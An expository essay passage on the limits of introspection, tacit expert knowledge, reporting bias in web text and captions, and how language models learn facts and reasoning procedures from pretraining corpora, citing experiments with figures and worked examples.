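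Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that these experiments had limits. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. The researchers also asked their questions after the event, and they accepted that someone they had coached and interrupted in the middle of deciding might do better. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself. On this view, much of what people say about their thinking can be accurate. A shopper could correctly report comparing the stockings one by one and settling on the last pair without knowing why that pair seemed best, but anyone who tried to learn from the report would not find out why either.

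Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, used a card trick to study how people explain their choices. As Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) describe it in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, an experimenter showed 80 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter then handed back the chosen photo and asked for reasons, but sometimes secretly swapped it for the other one. People noticed only 27.5% of the swaps, and the rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made.

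Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the trick with 30 students and added a guided interview. Each student faced three swaps. After two, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. For the third, the photo stayed face down while the interviewer spent 17 to 45 minutes taking the student back through the choice. The interviewer asked the student to picture the two photos again and say what they had looked at first and what happened next, but never asked "why". Students noticed the swap in 80% of trials after a guided interview and in 33% without one. They also said more in the guided interview, about 2,900 words on average compared with 208. One described holding the first face in mind and laying it over the second "like a tracing".

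People therefore remember more about a decision than they volunteer when someone asks for reasons. The experiment is weaker evidence that the guided descriptions were true, because noticing a swapped photo only requires remembering the face. The interviewers also knew which photos they had swapped, and the students in the ordinary trials didn't spend half an hour recalling what they had seen. A comparison group that spent the same time trying to remember the photos without the interview would help show what the interview contributed.

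*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) examines choices in which people already knew the factors involved. Participants chose 100 times between two homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers used a statistical model to calculate each person's weights from their choices, and correlated these with the weights the person reported. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for choices between films. Asked to predict the result for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed 0.44 on average.

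Participants might have worked out their weights by looking back at their choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to someone else and paid that observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the people who had made the choices knew something that their choices didn't reveal. They knew less about their method, with between 35% and 47% correctly reporting which mental shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

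These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. Morris and colleagues had named every relevant factor in advance and told participants to pay attention to how they chose, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no reason to notice the position of the stockings. By the same reasoning, someone who writes that they chose a camera for its weight and battery life may well be right about how much those mattered to them, without knowing that the shop's display also influenced them.

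### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud protocol, a person says whatever comes to mind while solving a problem, and the researcher records it as data. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the theory behind the method in 1980. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "seven sixes, forty-two, carry four", and these words may already be passing through their mind. If the researcher asks why they carry the 4, they have to do new thinking to come up with an explanation. Ericsson and Simon predicted that thinking aloud would slow people down without affecting how well they did, but that explaining could affect it.

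In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 comparisons between people who talked during a task and people who did it silently, with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03, where 0 means no relationship), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. Talking of any kind tended to make the task take longer. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the data came from many experiments.

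Web text contains many explanations but few think-aloud transcripts. A textbook writer has usually solved a problem before writing out the solution, so the page records a second, tidier round of thinking. That may make it better for teaching, but it is worse evidence of how anyone found the answer. A think-aloud transcript would show whether a pupil multiplied in columns or kept adding 17, but a person may perform just as well while talking and still omit most of what goes on in their head. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people can report what they retrieve from memory but not how they retrieve it.

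Some thinking may also suffer when people try to say it aloud. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) examines insight problems, which people tend to get stuck on until the answer arrives suddenly. In one example, a man dies in a car crash and his injured son goes to hospital, where the doctor cries, "This child is my son!" The doctor is the boy's mother. Solving the riddle takes hardly any step-by-step reasoning once the reader stops assuming that the doctor is a man.

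In the first of four experiments, Schooler and colleagues interrupted people halfway through a problem and asked some to describe their strategy while others did something unrelated. Those who described their strategy then solved fewer problems. In the third, people talked freely while they worked, as Ericsson and Simon recommend. This lowered their success on insight problems but had no effect on ordinary ones. Schooler and colleagues suggest that talking draws attention to thoughts that are easy to put into words, at the expense of memory searches that aren't. They also cite a 1937 experiment by Helen Durkin, who asked people to talk through such problems and found that they usually went quiet just before solving them.

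Later experiments have not consistently reproduced the effect, and it may depend more on whether a problem is spatial than on whether it requires insight. In *Verbalization and problem solving*, Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty had forty people work silently and forty talk as they solved insight and ordinary problems, with verbal and spatial examples of each. Talking did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but no more on insight problems than on ordinary ones. Someone turning a shape around in their head has to translate it into words before they can say anything, and the translation may get in the way. Transcripts are therefore likely to record spatial thinking least fully, though they are some of the best written records of thought.

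### Thinking without words

Psychologists have also tried to measure how much of everyday thinking happens in words. In *The phenomena of inner experience*, Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) gave 30 students beepers that sounded at random moments. The students noted what was in their mind just before each beep, and an interviewer later helped them describe it. Inner speech was present in about 26% of the sampled moments and mental images in about 34%. In about 22%, students reported a definite thought with neither words nor images, which Hurlburt calls unsymbolised thinking. The share of samples with inner speech ranged from zero for some students to three-quarters for others.

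These figures depend on the kind of self-report that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted, and some critics suspect that unsymbolised thoughts are inner speech that people failed to notice. The students also heard the beeps during their ordinary lives, so the percentages may not hold for someone working on a proof. A thought that does not occur in words is not necessarily hard to put into words, since the students managed to describe theirs to an interviewer.

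*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) draws on two kinds of evidence about the brain. The first comes from people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Some of them can hardly produce or understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic, play chess, or work out what caused an event. In a 2005 experiment by Rosemary Varley and colleagues, three men with severe aphasia could not reliably tell who was doing what to whom in a sentence when the roles could be swapped, but they understood that 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. The second kind of evidence is brain imaging. In healthy people, the areas on the left side of the brain that respond strongly to reading or hearing sentences respond little or not at all when they do sums, solve logic puzzles, or think about other people's beliefs.

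The aphasia evidence shows that adults can reason in these ways after losing most of their language, but not that they could have learned to do so without language, because nearly all of them had decades of speech and schooling before their stroke. Deaf children who get access to a sign language late are often slow to understand that other people can hold false beliefs, and adults whose languages lack words for large exact numbers have trouble keeping track of such quantities. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that language passes on knowledge that people then use in thinking. The aphasia evidence is also mixed. Juliana Baldo and colleagues (2005), in *Is problem solving dependent on language?*, found that stroke patients with worse language also tended to do worse on a card-sorting test of reasoning. This could be because damage that affects language often spreads to neighbouring areas, but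 healthy people in the same research also sorted cards less well when they had to keep repeating a sound.

Even if Fedorenko and colleagues are entirely right, much of the reasoning that hardly involves the brain's language areas could still appear in text. Arithmetic is an example, since people can write out every step of a sum. To find out what a corpus is missing, theorists have to ask whether people described their thinking, and whether they could have, regardless of where in the brain it took place.

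### What surgeons leave out

The best measurements of how much experts omit come from surgery, where teachers have a strong reason to be complete. For *The use of cognitive task analysis to improve instructional descriptions of procedures* (2012), Richard Clark, an educational psychologist at the University of Southern California, and colleagues asked trauma surgeons to explain how to insert an emergency shunt in the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided left out nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The researchers identified the necessary steps through cognitive task analysis, a structured interview in which experts go through a task and explain at each point what they do, what they decide and what would change that decision.

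A second study, by Maura Sullivan, Clark and colleagues (2014), filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the neck. The researchers compared each lesson with a list of 46 steps that they had compiled from interviews:

| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 73% |

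The surgeons often mentioned an action without explaining it, and they said how to perform only 13% of the actions on the list. In separate interviews, the same surgeons described 44% of the steps without help and 66% after structured questions.

Only a few surgeons took part in either study, so the exact percentages may not apply to other professions. Every step on the list was one that at least one surgeon had put into words, so the omitted steps could all be described. A surgeon's sense of how hard to press is probably missing from both the lessons and the list. If written instructions are like these lessons, their writers could have supplied much of the missing material in answer to the right questions. That material might be spread across several experts, since even with prompting these surgeons left out a third of the list on average.

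### The laser and three kinds of tacit knowledge

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The physicists were experts in the field and could work from published articles, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. The teams that succeeded had visited or telephoned people who already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Even some teams with such contacts failed.

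Some lasers failed because the wire between a large capacitor and one of the electrodes was too long. Some people who had working lasers didn't know the wire had to be short. They had copied the layout of an earlier machine, so their wires were short anyway, and they had no reason to mention the length in an article. Other information was missing because laboratories were competing and didn't answer every question fully. Once someone identified the wire as the problem, they could explain it in one sentence.

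Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. The wire is an example of relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but don't, because they are keeping it secret, don't realise that others need it, or don't realise that they know it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in it. Cycling in traffic requires it, because a cyclist has to know what a driver's glance means, and such conventions differ between cities and keep changing. As Chuma and colleagues summarise Collins's view, people can make relational knowledge explicit and machines can reproduce somatic knowledge, but nobody will be able to make collective knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future.

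Under this division, more text or better questions should help fill a corpus's gaps in relational knowledge, while gaps in somatic knowledge require measurements of bodies and materials. Collective knowledge is the hardest case to judge, because web text is itself part of a society's life. Millions of cyclists and drivers complain about each other online, and a model trained on these complaints may learn quite a lot about what a glance between them means, though it will learn it late and mostly from the kinds of people who post.

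Collins also described evidence in favour of learning from language. He spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, without doing their experiments or calculations. In 2006 he and a gravitational-wave physicist each wrote answers to seven technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist. He calls this ability interactional expertise, which means fluency in a specialism's language without the ability to practise it. Collins and colleagues found something similar with colour-blind people, who had grown up hearing others talk about colour all the time. When they pretended to see colours normally, judges could not reliably identify them from their written answers.

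Collins acquired his fluency through years of conversation with physicists who corrected his mistakes, so this result is less encouraging for text-only models than it looks. He distinguishes this fluency from what someone can learn by reading journal articles, which he thinks leaves a reader unable to tell which papers specialists take seriously. A corpus falls somewhere between conversation and journal articles, since it also contains forum arguments and mailing lists. The tests also measured only what people could say, so they give no reason to think that Collins could have repaired a detector.

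### Too much to write down, or impossible to write down

Collins thinks somatic knowledge stays tacit for a practical reason. Physicists can explain how a bicycle stays upright, but a rider can't do the calculations fast enough to use them. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues instead that people can't write such knowledge down even in principle. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a master butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on how hard he has been pressing, which depends on the earlier angle of his wrist. All of these change continuously. Cheng argues that if-then rules can't capture this process, however many someone writes, because they break it into separate cases. Better instruments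 and faster computers should eventually make somatic knowledge explicit if Collins is right, but not if Cheng is.

Cheng's evidence is mostly historical. In the 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. These programs worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach. Language models, which store what they learn as continuous numbers, have far surpassed them. Cheng concludes that the best abilities of language models must be the ones that no readable set of rules can express.

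The history shows that the rules engineers managed to collect were not good enough, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that no set of rules could be. The findings on surgeons also suggest a simpler reason for some of the failures, since an engineer who asks an expert for rules may get less than half of them. Continuous, interdependent variables can also be written down. The equations for one pendulum hanging from another take up a few lines, although each pendulum's movement constantly affects the other's. Cheng counts mathematical formulas as discrete tools that only approximate reality, but a good approximation is enough to keep a bicycle upright. The argument is more convincing about human readers. An apprentice could have a complete set of equations for carving an ox and still be unable to carve one. This suggests separating two questions that people in this dispute tend to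 treat as one, whether anyone can write a skill down and whether a person could learn the skill from what they wrote.

Chuma and colleagues divide the problem in another way. Some knowledge is tacit only until someone asks the right question. Other knowledge disappears when people make it explicit, like the skill of Polanyi's pianist, who falters when he attends to his fingers. They illustrate the second kind with a computer memory of their own design. It stores linked records and finds each one by a vote among many blocks of memory. If the designers let the memory tolerate errors, the blocks don't always agree, and the share that agree serves as a measure of confidence. For a chain of n links,

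confidence in the chain ≈ (share of blocks that agree at each link)ⁿ

Suppose 90% agree at each link. A route with two links then scores 0.81 and a route with five scores 0.59, so the memory ranks the direct route higher, although nobody designed it to prefer direct routes. If the designers repair every error so that they can check each link exactly, agreement rises to 100% at every link. Both routes then score 1, and the memory no longer ranks the direct route higher.

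However, Chuma and colleagues point out that the general law behind the ranking can still be stated, as the formula shows, so the knowledge they describe is unsayable in a much weaker sense than Cheng's. Their proof also applies only to the kind of memory they study, and the comparison with a pianist's skill is an analogy. Most of the evidence from people concerns knowledge that they can put into words when asked the right question. Structured questions recovered some of what the surgeons had omitted, and a visit to another laboratory often provided what the laser articles had left out.

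### Explanations drawn from what experts do

A language model might be able to work out an expert's method from a record of the expert's decisions, without anyone having to question the expert. Cho, Funk and colleagues tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026). They used real online conversations in which a child aged roughly six to eleven makes a mistake. An earlier research team had asked expert teachers to write the reply they would have given. That team had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and turned their answers into three steps for dealing with a mistake.

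Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these conversations, with both novice and expert replies, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a list of steps. Then they recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics and gave them different guidance, or none. Each person replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake. Between 85 and 99 people in each group remained in the analysis:

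| Guidance for the novices | Average points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Exactly three steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations | 0.46 |
| Three steps from interviews with expert tutors | 0.43 |
| Any number of steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations | −0.09 |

Novices given the last kind of guidance scored about as well as the experts. They scored 0.52 points better than novices who used the steps from the interviews, a statistically significant difference. Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell.

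Some of the advantage of GPT-4o's guidance may come from its format. The successful version had eight steps, while the interview guidance had three. When GPT-4o also had to produce exactly three steps, its guidance was no better than the interview guidance. The improvement was also limited to caring, since the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. The second of the eight steps told tutors to acknowledge the student's effort, and around 60% of the novices' replies in that group opened with a phrase such as "Great job". The expert tutors had also put encouragement into words, but as one of ten options within a step.

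Cho and colleagues did a related test in which GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. When it followed the steps it had drawn from the conversations, its replies scored higher on usefulness than when it followed either of two sets of general tutoring tips from university websites, by 0.40 and 0.60 points. This is some evidence that it had learned more than politeness. Overall scores were about the same, because the replies based on general tips scored well on caring.

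The scoring is a bigger problem. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies, and their rankings matched GPT-4o's fairly well overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). In the test where GPT-4o wrote the replies, the experts' own replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote without guidance. Either an unguided model from 2024 was already nearly as good as expert teachers at writing these replies, or the scores miss much of what makes the teachers expert. The study did not measure whether the children learned more.

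## Counts of what writers say and leave unsaid

Surgeons leave out steps that they could describe if asked. Most writers also leave out facts that their readers already know. Recipes, for example, don't mention that the baker breathes while kneading. Researchers measure this kind of omission by counting how often a phrase occurs in a large body of text, then comparing the count with how often the event it describes happens, or with what people say when asked directly.

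### More murders than breaths

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the difference between how often things happen or hold and how often people write about them. They took phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text that Google had collected around 2006:

| Written more often | Count | Written less often | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
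| his/her/my/your eye(s) | 18,455,030 | his/her/my/your spleen | 47,216 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 |

A program that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would infer that most people have no spleen and that murder is more common than breathing. Official figures for the United States in 2006 show 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

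The counts are crude. Many of the murders are fictional, "breathed" is only one way to write about breathing, and the crash phrases cover every year and country. Correcting for this would change the ratios, but could hardly make them match how often people actually murder and breathe.

Gordon and Van Durme start from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people in conversation try to say as much as the listener needs and no more. A speaker will mention that a man has one leg, but not that a man has two. Gordon and Van Durme add that people write about what interests them, even when it is unsurprising, and leave out unusual things that don't matter, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. People hardly ever write down some knowledge, such as the fact that solid objects keep their shape, because they acquire it before they can talk.

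Text can still imply obvious facts that writers don't state. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Even "a blue pencil" suggests that pencils aren't usually blue. A reader who knows that people mention exceptions can therefore correct for some of the bias, but a program that only counts phrases can't.

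### What a model would learn about bananas

*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. That is 4.32 uses of "green banana" for every use of "yellow banana".

Suppose a model is predicting a text about fruit and has reached a point where the writer is about to call a banana either green or yellow. Suppose also that nine in ten of the bananas people see are yellow. The average loss, worked out as in pretraining, depends on whether the model's probabilities follow the bananas or the books:

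| Probabilities follow | Green | Yellow | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bananas | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.89 |
| The books | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Training lowers the loss, so it moves the model towards the second row. Even a model that had information about the true colour of bananas would have a lower loss if it predicted "green" here.

But the calculation covers only one position in a sentence. After "Most bananas are", a writer is much more likely to put "yellow", and a model that uses the earlier words well can learn to predict different words in the two positions. Context also helps with idioms, since "black sheep" usually refers to a disreputable relative rather than a sheep's color. How much of the bias a model inherits therefore depends on how well it distinguishes these contexts.

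### Small models and larger ones

The language models of 2019 and 2020 were bad at distinguishing how often things happen from how often people write about them. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) used published statistics to estimate how often people do or undergo various things in a lifetime, from blinking to being murdered. They compared these estimates with phrase counts and with the probabilities that three models gave to sentences about a person. On a scale where 0 means identical proportions, the phrase counts were 2.94 away from real life. Facebook's RoBERTa was 3.08 away, and Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 were both 3.77 away.

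The models' estimates were more accurate than the text counts for some everyday actions, such as eating and blinking, but less accurate overall, mainly because the models exaggerated rare events even more than the text did. BERT, for example, greatly overestimated dying, perhaps because it had trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. When Shwartz and Choi asked GPT-2 what happened after a man turned on a tap, one continuation had water gushing out of the sink and another had the man's blood spraying everywhere. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models correctly treat impossible events as improbable because such events hardly ever appear in text. Models have more difficulty separating likely events from unlikely but possible ones, because people write so much about unlikely events.

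Paik and colleagues tested colour more systematically, asking crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. Writers named a colour in an average of 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. For single-colour objects, the colour mentioned most often in books matched people's first choice only 44% of the time. The best of the text-only models, which included GPT-2 and RoBERTa, matched it 43% of the time, and the models' colours were closer to the books' than to people's. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can understand. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) found that models with access to images did better, but they still matched Wikipedia's colours more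 closely than people's.

Later tests of much larger text-only models overturned most of this result. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, which had up to 540 billion weights, on the same objects. They asked each model to complete the sentence "It is known that most bananas have the color", replacing "bananas" with each object in turn. On single-colour objects, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82% and the largest PaLM model 81%, nearly twice the score of the phrase counts. Of ten PaLM errors the researchers examined, only one was a clear mistake, a red picnic basket. As the models grew, their answers became more like people's and, beyond a certain size, stopped becoming more like the phrase counts.

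The models were given five sample questions with answers before producing those scores. Without the samples, GPT-3 scored 71% and PaLM 53%, so some of the improvement came from the samples showing what sort of answer the researchers wanted. Liu and colleagues also offer two explanations that don't require a model to understand colour. A large model may remember longer passages that state the typical colour, or it may have learned that "most" signals a typical colour while a description without it signals an unusual one. Either way, the model would still have got a fact about the world from text that mostly leaves it out.

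### What captions leave out

Adding pictures to a corpus doesn't remove reporting bias, because multimodal models learn much of what pictures mean from captions, and people write captions with the same habits. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched several collections of captions for words about position, number, absence, and before and after, then checked samples by hand to see how many really described the picture. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, an estimated 0.1% described where one thing was in relation to another, 0.1% said that something was absent, 0.2% described what came before or after, and 1.7% gave a count, while the word "black" alone appeared in 3.2%.

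Kamath and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they gave people 100 photographs to caption and one of several sets of instructions. Under the instructions for COCO, a standard collection of captioned photos, people mentioned that something was absent in two captions out of 100, and what came before or after in two. When the researchers asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Part of the second increase came from lifting a ban, because the COCO instructions told people not to describe the past or future. Still, most of what was missing was easy to put into words. Asking for longer captions didn't have the same effect, because people wrote more of what they would have mentioned anyway.

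Across 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, more data and more weights also brought no improvement on position or time and very little on absence. Commercial models did far better. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, correctly answered 98% of the questions about position and 97% of those about before and after, but only 65% of those about which feature an object in a photo lacked. Its training data are secret, so it is impossible to tell whether size or better captions explain its higher scores.

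### Does the bias survive in current models?

Nobody seems to have repeated Liu and colleagues' test on text-only models from 2025 or 2026. The newer colour studies mostly use models trained on images as well as text. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), for instance, models trained on images and captions had to match words to colours on a board. They often got the broad colour right, including yellow for bananas, but usually missed the particular shade that people agree on. These results can't show how much the text contributed to the errors. Given how well GPT-3 did in 2022, it would be surprising if a current model got the colour of a banana wrong when asked directly.

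The bias is more likely to survive in the probabilities behind a model's words. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) warn researchers not to treat these probabilities as estimates of how often things happen. If a bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model continuing a story about the coin will follow the habits of people who write about coins. A model trained to guess right as often as possible should say "heads" every time. Neither gives 60%, even if the model could have stated that figure. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to write down the probability instead. Tests that use word probabilities, like Shwartz and Choi's, may therefore underestimate what a model has learned about the world. They are still good tests of what it will write when nobody asks for the facts, as in a story or a simulated conversation.

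### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Counting phrases can show what writers say about bananas, but searching for a pair of words won't find reasoning in a corpus. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) started from a model's answers and looked for the documents that had made those answers more likely.

The obvious way to do this is to delete one document, train the model again and see how the answer's probability changes. That is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents, so Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate the change from the finished model. For each document they calculate how training on it would push each of the model's weights, and they do the same for the answer. A document that pushes the weights the same way as the answer gets a positive score:

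influence ≈ a · H⁻¹ · d

Here d is the document's push, a is the answer's push, and H measures how sharply the loss on the whole corpus rises when the weights move. Dividing by H gives less credit for pushing on weights that can't move much without sharply raising the loss on the rest of the corpus.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the answer pushes the first by 2 and the second by 1. One document pushes only the first weight and another pushes only the second, each by 2. If the corpus holds the first weight with a strength of 4 and the second with a strength of 1, the documents score 2 × 2 ÷ 4 = 1 and 1 × 2 ÷ 1 = 2. The second document matters more, even though the answer depends less on the weight it pushes. A score of 1 means the document made the answer about 2.7 times as likely. Real models have billions of weights, so researchers can only approximate H.

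Ruis and colleagues applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They scored 5 million documents from the models' pretraining corpus, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The factual questions included the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved finding the slopes of lines, solving basic equations and doing simple arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the models wrote out their steps.

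The researchers checked whether pairs of questions shared influential documents. Questions that needed the same method with different numbers tended to, especially questions about slopes, but most pairs of factual questions did not. Individual documents also usually mattered less to reasoning answers than to factual ones. The researchers then looked for each question's answer in its 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For reasoning questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger.

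Instead, they found documents that explained methods. To get the slope of a line through (2, 3) and (5, 9), for example, a pupil divides the rise, 6, by the run, 3, and gets 2. Documents that explained this procedure in code or mathematics were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied about ten times its expected share of the most influential documents. Code was also over-represented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so it doesn't always help.

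This is evidence that corpora contain reasoning in a form models can use, at least where people write methods down. A page that explains slopes includes the steps because its purpose is to teach them. The findings don't extend to methods nobody explains, and the questions were much easier than those current models can answer.

### How far to trust the tracing

Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the corpus, so the models might have depended on rare documents that the sample missed. They acknowledge this but think it unlikely for such simple sums. They also found answers to many of the arithmetic steps in low-scoring documents elsewhere in the sample. Their estimates leave out the attention layers, which carry information from one word to another, and the later training on sample answers. In a separate check, they retrained a model after removing high-scoring documents from a smaller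 training set. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random, so the scores do reflect some real influence on the model.

Repetition causes another problem. If thousands of pages state that 7 − 4 = 3, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score even if the model memorised the sum. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) examines this with invented facts, which a model can learn only from the documents that state them. Redundant documents and distractors each made the tracing less accurate, and both are common on the web. This objection applies less to the slope results than to the sums, since few pages are likely to give the slope between two arbitrary points.

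Later work has tried to confirm such estimates by changing the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces particular components inside models to the documents that shaped them, then changes that part of the training data to see how the components develop, which gives stronger evidence than a score alone. Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers could concentrate on text that demonstrates varied procedures instead of trying to cover every case. But *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the documents that have influenced a model most may not be the best ones to train it on next.

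### Joining facts from different pages

Answering many questions requires combining facts that no single page puts together. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France probably doesn't mention the weather in Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use what it learned from the page on Paris.

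Bread works the same way. One page explains that cold kitchens slow down yeast, and another that slow yeast makes dense loaves. Suppose the yeast is slow in 80% of cold kitchens, and that loaves come out dense 70% of the time with slow yeast and 10% of the time otherwise. If cold affects the loaf only through the yeast,

P(dense | cold) = (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.58

If a model's training text never mentions cold kitchens and dense loaves on the same page, the model has little basis for directly guessing how likely a loaf made in a cold kitchen is to be dense. It may fall back on the share of all loaves that are dense, say 25%. Writing down the step about yeast raises its estimate to 58% without any new information about the world.

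Prystawski and colleagues proved that steps of this kind reduce error in a simplified case, where the facts form a chain and the learner sees only neighbouring pairs. They then trained small language models from scratch on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no facts that influenced one another. Each training sample showed only some of the facts, and certain pairs never appeared together. When the samples contained facts that closely influenced one another, the models estimated how the facts in the missing pairs were related much better if they first wrote out other facts that they chose themselves. When the samples contained nearly all the facts, these steps made little difference. A model trained on those fuller samples and answering directly needed over three times as much training to do as well as one that used local samples and steps.

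Steps failed when the facts that appeared together had little influence on one another, because the models then had no reliable links to join. The artificial worlds were also easier to learn from than the web, because facts appeared in each sample at their true rates. Bakers are more likely to write about a cold kitchen when something has gone wrong. If yeast is slow in 80% of cold kitchens but in 95% of those that bakers post about, the same calculation from their posts gives 67% instead of 58%. A longer chain can add an error at every link.

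## The mixed quality of web data and what filtering does

Web pages give a skewed picture of the world, and many are also badly written or pointless. In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that a random document from a leading laboratory's pretraining data is "total garbage". He described stock tickers, stray symbols and "slop", with anything like a *Wall Street Journal* article extremely rare. He said he didn't know how training on such material works at all, but supposed that with enough of it the noise cancels out and some signal remains. The laboratories keep their datasets secret, so outsiders can't check this directly, but researchers have audited public corpora made from similar pages.

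### What the pages are

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, an influential corpus made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The website that supplied the most text was Google's collection of patents. Up to about a tenth of those patents had probably been machine-translated, because they came from patent offices that require languages other than English. Just over half the pages in C4 were on servers in the United States. India, despite its many English speakers, hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States.

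Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a more recent corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 kinds of page. They had a large language model label a sample, then trained a small classifier to copy its labels across the whole corpus. Some of the results were:

| Kind of page | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% |
| Product page | 11.5% |
| News article | 9.0% |
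| Comment section | 8.3% |
| List of a site's contents | 7.9% |
| Encyclopedia-style article | 3.6% |
| Tutorial, including recipes | 3.6% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% |
| Spam and adverts | 2.2% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% |

By this count, Karpathy's description is too harsh, because even if all the product pages, content lists and spam are worthless, that is only about a fifth of the text. But Wettig and colleagues had cut their raw data from 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion before they sorted it, and their labels don't show whether a blog post is accurate or even readable. Karpathy also complained about factual mistakes and nonsense, which can appear on any kind of page.

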